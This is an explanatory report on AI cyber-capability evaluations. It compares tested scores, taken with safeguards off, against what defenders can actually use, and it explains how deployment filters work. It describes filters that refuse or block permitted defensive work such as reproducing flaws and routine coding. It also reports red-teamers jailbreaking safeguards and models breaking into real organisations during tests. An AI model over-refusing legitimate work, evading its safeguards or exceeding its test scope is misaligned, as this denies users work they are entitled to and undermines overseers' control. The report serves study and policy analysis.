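# Why AI attack-capability scores may overstate what defenders can use

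## What a capability score measures and what a user gets

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to design a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms also run them. Such testing has a short history, separate from that of general safety testing. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, lists earlier efforts, including a scheme by Shevlane and colleagues for evaluating extreme risks. Phuong and colleagues then turned that scheme into working tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, spread copies of itself (self-proliferation) and reason about itself.

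Developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its member companies set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards where the model could otherwise enable serious harm. All the members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

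A common format for cyber tests is the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario, tells it that secret information (the "flag") is on another machine in the network, and leaves it to break in by any method it can find. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that the company began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added harder tests. In one of these, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, the model starts from known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to build an exploit, a program that turns a software flaw into control over the machine. Opus 5 built a complete exploit in 131 of 250 attempts (52.4%). The test environment left out some of the browser's outer defences, and Anthropic had switched off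 its default safeguards.

People read a figure like that in two ways. A bank's head of security may see it as a warning that criminals with this model could turn about half of their attempts into working exploits. It may also look like good news, because the bank's own staff could use the same model to learn which flaws are dangerous and fix them first. Developers encourage both readings. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes cybersecurity as dual use, since the ability that helps a team find and fix a flaw can also help someone exploit it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the sign-up page for a programme for vetted security staff, calls such capabilities "force multipliers" for defenders and acknowledges that attackers may want them too.

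The promise holds only if the bank has the same access as the tester, and usually the bank does not. Anthropic states in the same announcement that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. In an August account of tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) explained that some cyber evaluations are run with safeguards deliberately lowered, to measure a model's underlying capability rather than its ordinary behavior in public use.

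### What the tester adds

Getting a model to show its full ability on a test takes work, which testers call elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one company's list of methods: further training on the skill in question, better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and whatever tools raise performance most. The company matches its effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about, not to those of an ordinary customer.

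A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on the task even if it could have written one. Testers therefore sometimes use a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests and not sold to the public. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tested several such models and found that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts. A score can therefore understate what the model could do, even while it overstates what a customer can get from it.

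A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold: software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. It also needs a budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), money, time and attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated company networks. In findings that Anthropic reprinted, the institute said higher limits would probably improve performance.

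A capability score can depend heavily on how many attempts the model is allowed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of developers' test reports, records one developer that counted a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. A defender who can run the model twelve times and easily check the results may get a success rate close to 72%, but one who can run it only once gets 10%.

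### Three layers of safeguard

"Safeguards off" can mean several things, because developers put safeguards in different places.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) separates refusals that developers train into a model's weights (its learned parameters) from those that come from a separate classifier. Trained refusals can persist after a tester has turned off every other safeguard. Bowen and colleagues note that the models kept refusing in one set of Meta's cyber tests "without guardrails". In the three incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models broke into real organisations during tests. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models.

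A deployment filter sits outside the model and screens requests and answers during use. The one on Opus 5 works in two stages. A detector that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a second AI model. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. A filter can also redirect a request instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had its older model Claude Opus 4.8 answer the requests that the filter caught, so customers still got a reply, though from a weaker model.

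Account checks use information about the person asking to set how strict a filter the account will face. They do not stop exploits by themselves. To join Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation has to identify itself and the applicant, describe its security work and attest to its own security controls. OpenAI listed three levels of access for GPT-5.5 alone, from the default to a special cyber version.

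Anthropic also lists offline monitoring among its safeguards. This monitoring happens after the event, so it would change a user's success rate only if it led the company to restrict the account.

### Comparing the two scores

Let S(m, g, h, b) be the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, where m is the model, g the safeguard setting, h the scaffold and b the budget. The tested score is S with the tester's four values. Write m′, g′, h′ and b′ for the values that a given defender has. That defender's usable score is then S(m′, g′, h′, b′), and the tested score overstates it by

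S(m, g, h, b) − S(m′, g′, h′, b′).

The capability score and the usable score must come from the same tasks, graded the same way, or the difference between them will partly reflect the tasks or the grading. The usable score also differs between a hobbyist, a hospital, a vetted security firm and an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) similarly states that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

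Changing one condition while holding the other three fixed shows how much it contributes to the score. The effect of the filter under the tester's other conditions is S(m, g, h, b) − S(m, g′, h, b). Two Anthropic products come close to providing this comparison. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which requires approval, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

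Published tests sometimes isolate the scaffold's effect in the same way. In ExploitBench, a test on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic ran Opus 5 in two setups, each with a limit of 300 turns. In the second, the scaffold told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. The average number of steps completed, out of 16, rose from 9.62 to 10.14. This small gain is not strictly due to the scaffold alone, because the prompt also pushed the model to use more of its 300 turns.

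Keeping m fixed can be hard. The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 than the one customers received. When a filter passes a request to a weaker model, as it did on Fable 5, changing g also changes m.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test with invented figures, a model attempts 100 exploit-building tasks. The tester turns the deployment filter off and uses a purpose-built scaffold and a large budget, and the model solves 60 tasks. A default user has the same model with the filter on, an ordinary coding tool as the scaffold and a small budget. The example assumes that the filter reduces successes to one-fifth of what they would otherwise be, the plainer scaffold to two-thirds and the smaller budget to three-quarters, and that these proportions hold whatever the other conditions are.

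| Filter | Scaffold | Budget | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Purpose-built | Large | 60 (tested score) |
| Off | Purpose-built | Small | 45 |
| Off | Ordinary | Large | 40 |
| Off | Ordinary | Small | 30 |
| On | Purpose-built | Large | 12 |
| On | Purpose-built | Small | 9 |
| On | Ordinary | Large | 8 |
| On | Ordinary | Small | 6 (usable score) |

The tested score is 60% and the usable score is 6%, a gap of 54 points. The effects of changing one condition at a time don't add up to that gap. Under the tester's conditions, turning the filter on lowers the score by 48 points, using the weaker scaffold by 20, and using the smaller budget by 15. These total 83 points, more than the 60 there were to lose. Under the default user's conditions, turning the filter off raises the score by 24 points, using the better scaffold by 3, and using the larger budget by 2, for a total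 of only 29.

The separate losses can't simply be added together because they overlap. A larger budget doesn't help with a task that the filter blocks, so adding the filter's loss to the budget's loss counts many of the same tasks twice. At the extreme, a filter that stops every task brings S to zero for any budget. For example, when Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on the company's cyber tests.

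Changing the conditions one after another gives losses that add up to 54, but the size of each loss depends on the order. With the filter first, the losses are 48 for the filter, 4 for the scaffold and 2 for the budget. With the filter last, they are 20 for the scaffold, 10 for the budget and 24 for the filter. A claim that safeguards lower a score by some number of points is therefore incomplete without the scaffold and budget used. For a defender deciding what to pay for, the useful figures are those measured starting from the defender's own conditions. In the example, a larger budget adds 2 points with the filter on and 10 with it off.

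In practice, these effects will not multiply so neatly. A longer run gives a filter more exchanges to screen and more chances to interrupt, so a larger budget would help even less than in the example. Anthropic weighted its filter's training towards long tasks of this sort. A filter that hands over to a weaker model should hinder users less than one that blocks, at least on tasks the weaker model can do.

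### Whether attack tasks measure defence

The comparisons above use the same tasks under different conditions. Even if tested and usable scores matched perfectly, exploit-building might still be a poor measure of defensive skill. Anthropic counts log analysis, patch deployment, threat hunting and incident response among the core defensive activities, and a test of exploit-building covers none of them.

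Two models can be almost equal at one skill and far apart at a closely related one. When Anthropic tested its models on open-source software, Opus 5 got at least as far as a crash on 79.4% of targets, and the stronger Mythos 5 did so on 80%. But Opus 5 produced complete exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A defender who wants to find and repair flaws in the organisation's own code might find the two models about equally useful, while an attacker would find Mythos 5 much more useful.

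Some defenders need to perform attack tasks. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report how they did it, write exploits and move through networks much as an intruder would. Anthropic acknowledges that this is day-to-day work for security professionals, but set out to block it on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. A fall from 60% to 6% on the same tasks is a direct loss for a penetration tester, though an analyst who spends the day reading logs may never notice it. Even the original 60% was weak evidence of how useful the model would be to that analyst.

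## How attack-capability tests are run, and why they aim for the maximum

Anthropic published the settings for its cyber tests of Claude Opus 5 in enough detail to show how hard the company pushed the model. The fullest account is of ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, built from 41 now-patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it. The patch is a good clue to where the flaw lies. The model must use the flaw to take control of the program while V8's own defences are on.

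Anthropic turned off its production safeguards and gave the model five attempts at each flaw, with at most 300 turns per attempt. It used the benchmark authors' scaffold and states that it did not use a custom one designed to raise scores. It lengthened the time limit from 5 hours to 12 because, at the settings where the model thinks longest before acting, a run could time out before the model had used its 300 turns. Anthropic wanted the turn limit to be the one that applied. The only real attempt to raise the score was the prompt to keep trying in the second setup, which gained little.

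Anthropic ran its other tests of Opus 5 with safeguards off too. In the Firefox test, the model had five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes. In the test on open-source software, it got an entry point into each program but no hint about where a flaw might be. CyScenarioBench, which the security-testing firm Irregular developed, comes closer to a watched network because it includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the intruder. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

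Opus 5 probably kept its trained refusals during the cyber tests, because switching off production safeguards does not turn it into a helpful-only model. Anthropic says its results come from the final version of the model, safeguards included, unless it specifies otherwise, and for most of the cyber tests it specifies only that the production safeguards were off. For some other tests, such as one of automated influence campaigns, it says it used a helpful-only version. For the open-source test, however, Anthropic wrote that "all safeguards" were off, which could mean more than the production safeguards. Refusals can't have lowered the Firefox results much. The model made at least partial progress in 218 of 250 attempts, so at most 32 can have ended in a refusal at the outset.

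Anthropic had gone further with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, testing several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some had the usual safety training, some were helpful-only, and one was the release candidate. Certain snapshots did better on cyber tests and others on biology or autonomy. Anthropic counted every score that any snapshot achieved, which it called a conservative approach.

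Pooling scores this way helps testers avoid missing an ability that one snapshot lacks. But the combined profile may not match any single model, including the one on sale. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. If two snapshots each have a true success rate of 50% and each makes ten attempts, the better of their two scores will average about 59%.

### Simulated company networks

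The UK AI Security Institute tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through machine by machine. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the usual test conditions. The Institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for easier capture-the-flag challenges, 50 million for harder ones, and 100 million for ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full takeover, and the Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Its progress was still rising when it reached the token limit.

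These ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. The Institute builds weaknesses into them, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody responds to alerts, so the model faces no penalty for a noisy attack. A penetration tester who ran the same model on the same range would have the same advantages, so these conditions don't in themselves create a gap between the tested score and a defender's usable score. They matter when someone uses the score to predict how an attack on a live company would go. The Institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

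By December 2026 the AI Security Institute had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

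GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost about $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs is a strong result, but it doesn't establish a 100% success rate. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in twenty such tests.

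Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the test, reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. They had no internet access.

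The Institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This seems right for the models' ability, since more tokens or better tools might take them further. It fits less well for their chances of breaking into a real company from outside, because the setup error let them skip part of that work. In the next version of the range, the Institute plans to have separate starting points outside and inside the network.

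The Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and said that its results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9 takes this to mean that neither filters nor safety training blocked the models. The results fit that reading, because OpenAI had put extra effort into building refusals into GPT-6 Astra itself, and a model still refusing hacking requests would be unlikely to complete every run.

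Irregular, another outside tester, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on short challenges in simulated network attack and 52% on those about evasion. The firm concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This need not contradict the Zero Energy result, because although the Institute's network was also hardened, the model had a head start there and no one was trying to stop it.

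### Why testers switch the safeguards off

If a developer tested a model only with its safeguards on, a low score could mean that the model was weak or that the safeguards had worked. The difference matters because a weak model might need little protection, while a strong one would need its safeguards to keep working. The developer can tell which is true only by testing the model with the safeguards off.

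Safeguards can fail, and Anthropic does not expect its own filters to be perfectly robust. Trajectory Labs, one of its contractors, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the safeguards on Opus 5 and completed one of the test tasks, using prompts tailored to that task. Two other firms completed none. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had five different prompts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one would work would be about 36%. That assumes the attempts are independent and ignores OpenAI's monitoring, so the real figure is probably lower, though still well above zero.

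An attacker might also steal the model's weights, run them without the deployment filter, and then try to train away the remaining refusals. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Attackers who can wait may not need to steal anything. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an analysis by the AI Security Institute, which found that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass, so testing a closed model with its safeguards off may give some warning of what anyone will be able to run within a year. The institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

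Attackers can try again after a failure, and at $168 a run, a criminal group could afford many runs. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts. An attack with that success rate would have about an 83% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, though, the first failure may alert the security staff, which would make later attempts harder. Retrying helps most with work an attacker can do in private, such as building an exploit against a copy of the software on their own machine.

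The remaining premise is that underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, U the cost of releasing it with too little protection if it does, and O the cost of restricting it needlessly if it does not. Extra protection is worthwhile when

p × U > (1 − p) × O, or equivalently p > O / (O + U).

If U is nine times O, the developer should add protection once p passes 10%, even if it thinks the model is probably not dangerous. OpenAI used a cautious standard of this kind before it released GPT-6 Astra, writing that it could not "rule out" that the model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

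OpenAI's definition of that level is another reason to test models hard. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A single clear success can be strong evidence that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, unless the tester tried hard to make the model succeed. Thesis9 reports that after GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the Institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

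These premises make a good case for testing with the safeguards off, but not for publishing only that score. A developer can take precautions at a low value of p and still report its best estimate of what the model does under several conditions, including those customers face. The cost O also deserves more attention than it usually gets in this argument, because it includes the defensive work that a filter prevents. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, warn that misjudging models does more harm as they become more capable. They are mainly concerned with attackers, but the warning also applies to restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary, because defenders lose more by going without a more capable model.

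### How close the tests come to a maximum

Testers who wanted a true maximum would build the best tools they could, make many attempts and keep spending until the results stopped improving. Most published cyber tests do much less than that.

The tests often use ordinary scaffolds. ExploitBench normally runs every model on the same one, which makes the models comparable but may leave some of their ability unused. Cheng and colleagues describe a case of this from May 2026. Only Mythos Preview had built a complete exploit on the standard scaffold, but another model then did so for 2 of the 41 flaws with a proprietary scaffold. ExploitGym, another exploit-building test, runs each model in the software its developer recommends. For Claude models, this is Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, which its customers also use.

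Budgets vary more. The baseline limit in ExploitGym is two hours, and an ExploitBench run ends after 300 turns. The Institute allows 100 million tokens per attempt, which is far more than most people would use on an everyday coding task but probably still too few to show the most a model can do. The budgets look more modest in dollars. The median cost of breaking into a hardened network, $168, is within reach of many attackers, and a company could easily approve it for a test of its own systems.

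Testers also make few attempts. Cheng and colleagues reported three per ExploitBench setup in May, and Anthropic reported five per flaw in July. With samples this small, chance can change a score a lot. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for its true success rate. Many of the published figures are averages over attempts, so a defender with the same model and settings could expect roughly the same result from a single run. The exceptions are tests that keep the best of several attempts, such as SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of theft from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), which keeps the best of eight.

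Some tests are now too easy to measure a model's maximum capability. Anthropic dropped one, CyberGym, because the best models could reach or nearly reach the top score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short network challenges, so a stronger model could not score higher on them.

A helpful-only model doesn't guarantee the highest score either. It may still refuse, as the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Retraining a model to comply can also change other behaviour, so a helpful-only version may be better or worse at a task than the released model for reasons unrelated to refusal. The uneven strengths of the Opus 4.6 snapshots show that testers can't assume two versions of a model will perform alike, though they don't prove that helpful-only training caused the differences.

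Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 and the Institute's test of the Astra models were clearly run with production safeguards off, a condition that an ordinary customer cannot reproduce at any price. Other conditions that can raise a cyber score vary from test to test. Anthropic used helpful-only snapshots for Opus 4.6 but apparently not for the main cyber tests of Opus 5. Few of these tests use scaffolds tuned to raise the score. The Institute's ranges use large token budgets, which are much less evident in the exploit-building tests.

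## How much attack capability production safeguards remove

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with its deployment filter off and then on. This test was a short addition to *ExploitGym*, a much larger study of how well AI models build exploits. University researchers designed the study. Its co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and industry partners arranged access to their models and helped with some of the runs.

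### GPT-5.5 with the filter off and on

ExploitGym is a set of 898 real software flaws, all since patched. 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 from Chrome's V8 engine and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. The model must then run its own code on the target, and it proves success by reading a secret value it has no permitted way to reach. An AI judge then checks that the model used the assigned flaw and not an easier one nearby.

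For the main results, Wang and colleagues ran the models under programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic remove their deployment filters for approved security research. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each flaw, and the target software ran without its standard protections. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 built exploits for 54, and none of the other four models exceeded 15.

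These percentages probably understate the models' skill. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and all the study's runs combined, including some six-hour ones, solved only 239. GPT-5.5 also captured the secret value another 90 times through a flaw other than the assigned one, which didn't count.

The researchers then switched OpenAI's default filter back on for GPT-5.5 and used their default instructions. In 88.2% of runs, the filter stopped the model before its first tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. The remaining runs averaged 4.4 requests to the model, compared with about 375 per task when the filter was off. In those runs, GPT-5.5 never got beyond examining the target, and it built no exploits.

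The filter removed all 120 of GPT-5.5's successful exploits, or 13.4 percentage points. The 88.2% figure is not the share of the model's ability that the filter removed, because the model would have failed most of these tasks anyway. If the filter had stopped 88.2% of runs at random and left the others alone, about 14 exploits would still have succeeded, so the later blocks mattered too.

The standard software protections removed less attack capability. Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with those protections on, including one that loads a program at unpredictable memory addresses, and GPT-5.5 still solved 21 of the 120 tasks it had solved before. However, software protections work against any attacker, while OpenAI's filter affects only people who use OpenAI's models.

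### Claude models with safeguards off and on

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has similar comparisons for that model and the older Opus 4.7. One test, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks. In each, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to find and reproduce it. An ExploitGym task begins roughly where a CyberGym task ends. The card also covers the Firefox test and the open-source software test.

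| Model | Test and result counted | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | ExploitGym: working exploit | 13.4% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | CyberGym: flaw reproduced | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | CyberGym: flaw reproduced | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Firefox: at least partial progress | 35.2% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% | 0% |
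| Opus 4.8 | Open-source software: control over a write outside the permitted memory | 18.1% | 4.9% |

On ExploitBench, Anthropic reports only that the default safeguards blocked the vast majority of exploit development by both models.

Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on CyberGym with safeguards off, but with safeguards on it reproduced about 15 flaws, against about 107 for Opus 4.7. A security team that upgraded because of the higher safeguards-off score would have got less from the newer model on this kind of task.

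The safeguards also were not most effective against the most dangerous work. On the open-source test, where the model has to start turning a flaw into an exploit, more than a quarter of Opus 4.8's successes at the level shown in the table remained with the safeguards on, compared with about one in eighty on CyberGym, where someone has already found the flaw.

The policy in the same card suggests the reverse. Anthropic wrote that it blocked exploit development by default but not vulnerability detection. A defender relying on that policy would have expected CyberGym-style work to go through, but nearly all of it failed. The filter may have treated a request to reproduce a flaw as the first step of an exploit, though Anthropic doesn't explain the result in the card.

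Anthropic's later filters are more restrictive. The system card for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. Because Opus 4.8 normally answers the flagged requests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks is "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's.

Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5, scores 78.8% on CyberGym with its safeguards off and 1.0% with them on. The lower score seems the better guide to what an ordinary customer can get from the fallback. Anthropic recommends that people whose security work Fable 5 blocks use Opus 4.8 through its verification programme, which would have little point if the fallback already ran without safeguards.

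Even on the more generous reading, the gap has grown as the models have improved. Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of its attempts on the Firefox test. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 98.0%, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. The card still lists Opus 4.8, which succeeded in at most 8.8% of attempts, as the fallback for the public version, Fable 5.1. If the filter catches every attempt, a Fable 5.1 customer has a success rate at least 89 points below the underlying model's, compared with about 80 points for a Fable 5 customer.

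### How a two-stage filter works

Anthropic has used the two-stage filter described earlier since Fable 5. The first stage, which Anthropic calls a probe, is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation a by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

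s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The probe flags the exchange if s is above some threshold. Because the model already computes the activations to answer, the probe can screen every exchange with little extra compute. The second model then checks only the exchanges the probe flags.

Invented figures can show why a developer would want both. Suppose the probe flags 99% of attack exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the second model confirms 98% of the flagged attacks and 10% of the flagged harmless exchanges. Together they block 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of the attack exchanges, and 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of the harmless ones. The second model takes more compute to run, but it has to examine only a small part of the traffic. Because it never examines attacks that the probe misses, the developer has to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms from it.

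Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% can interrupt many harmless tasks, because a model working as an agent may go through hundreds of exchanges on one task. If each exchange had an independent 0.5% chance of being blocked, a harmless task of 100 exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one interruption. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since the filter might repeatedly block work on memory-corruption bugs but never block work on a payroll system.

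Because a probe depends on one model's activations, Anthropic trains probes for particular models. The same policy can therefore affect two models differently, which may partly explain why safeguards lowered Opus 4.8's CyberGym score more than Opus 4.7's. For both models, Anthropic described probe-based filters and did not mention a second stage.

Developers also choose how strict to make a filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, its updated filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to raise fewer false alarms than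 Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Opus 5. Any comparison with safeguards off and on therefore applies to one version of a filter, and the next version may be stricter or looser.

### Refusals and weaker skills inside the model

None of these comparisons measures the effect of trained refusals, because the model has the same ones in both runs. ExploitGym gives some idea of that effect, because the programmes that removed the deployment filters left the models' training unchanged. Wang and colleagues recorded that GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the 898 tasks (4.0%) for safety reasons and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 declined 23 (2.6%).

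The models' refusals prevented even fewer exploits. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 862 tasks it did not refuse, and at that rate it would have solved about two of the 36 it refused. GLM-5.1 solved only four tasks in all, so its refusals probably prevented none. The deployment filter, by contrast, eliminated all 120 of GPT-5.5's exploits. Refusals may now account for more of the reduction, at least at OpenAI, which put more effort into training GPT-6 Astra to refuse.

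Developers can also try to make the model itself less skilled at hacking. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means trying to reduce cyber skill more than other skills. Such a model might fail at an exploit even if it doesn't refuse and no filter blocks it.

In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 built 7 exploits, while the older Opus 4.6 built 15. The lower count could mean that Anthropic's experiment worked, but Opus 4.7 also ran at a lower reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and it averaged 54 requests per task, against 286 for Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early too, so this behavior need not have come from Anthropic's experiment.

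On CyberGym, however, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6 according to *Section 3*, an online transcription of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The experiment may have affected exploit-building more than the search for flaws, or Opus 4.7 might have scored even higher without it. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the experiment.

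A reduction of this kind, whatever its size, does not make a capability score overstate what defenders can use, because testers and customers use the same weakened model. The disadvantage is that developers cannot undo it for the defenders they trust. A developer can lift a filter for an approved penetration tester within minutes, but restoring a missing skill would take more training or a different model.

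### Why a block rate on attack tasks is not a defender's loss

A near-zero score on an exploit-building test mostly confirms that the filter works as its developer intended. A capability loss close to 100% is probably a fair estimate for a penetration tester whose job is building exploits with the default version of GPT-5.5. The exploit tests don't measure the loss for people who install patches or reverse-engineer captured malware, both of which Anthropic intends to allow.

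A team's total loss depends on its mix of work. If w is the share of its work that goes to each kind of task, and l is the fraction of that work which the filter stops, then

total loss = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₙlₙ

Suppose a team spends 5% of its time building exploits, 25% looking for flaws in source code and 70% on everything else. If the filter stops all of the exploit-building, a fifth of the flaw-finding and 2% of the rest, the team loses 5% + 5% + 1.4%, or 11.4% of its work. ExploitGym supplies a figure only for the exploit-building part of this sum.

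The average trigger rate across all customers doesn't show how often safeguards interrupt security teams. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions from people who never do security work, as well as requests caught by the filters for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If security teams accounted for 3% of sessions, the filter could interrupt every one of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%.

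The zero scores also reflect what happens when users ask openly. Wang and colleagues used default instructions, and Anthropic did not try to evade the safeguards in its cyber tests on Fable 5. Most defenders would also ask openly, so the results apply reasonably well to them but are weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who would keep trying.

Of the tests with published scores for safeguards both on and off, CyberGym comes closest to everyday defence, since a developer who receives a bug report often has to reproduce the flaw before fixing it. Its results may be out of date because, starting with Opus 5, Anthropic lets all customers search source code for flaws, although it still blocks the same search in compiled programs. With safeguards on, Opus 5 might therefore score far higher on CyberGym than Opus 4.8's 1.0%. But Anthropic had dropped the test by then, and it published Opus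 5's scores on the remaining cyber tests only with safeguards off. Although CyberGym was too easy to separate the strongest models, it could still have shown how much of their ability the new safeguards let through.

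## Which defensive requests are refused

Reproducing a reported flaw is one of several jobs in which defenders have to carry out part of an attack. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI refusals, reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, considers it almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. He explains that a suspected flaw may sit in code that an attacker could hardly ever reach, depend on a rare configuration, or not allow the action that the developers fear.

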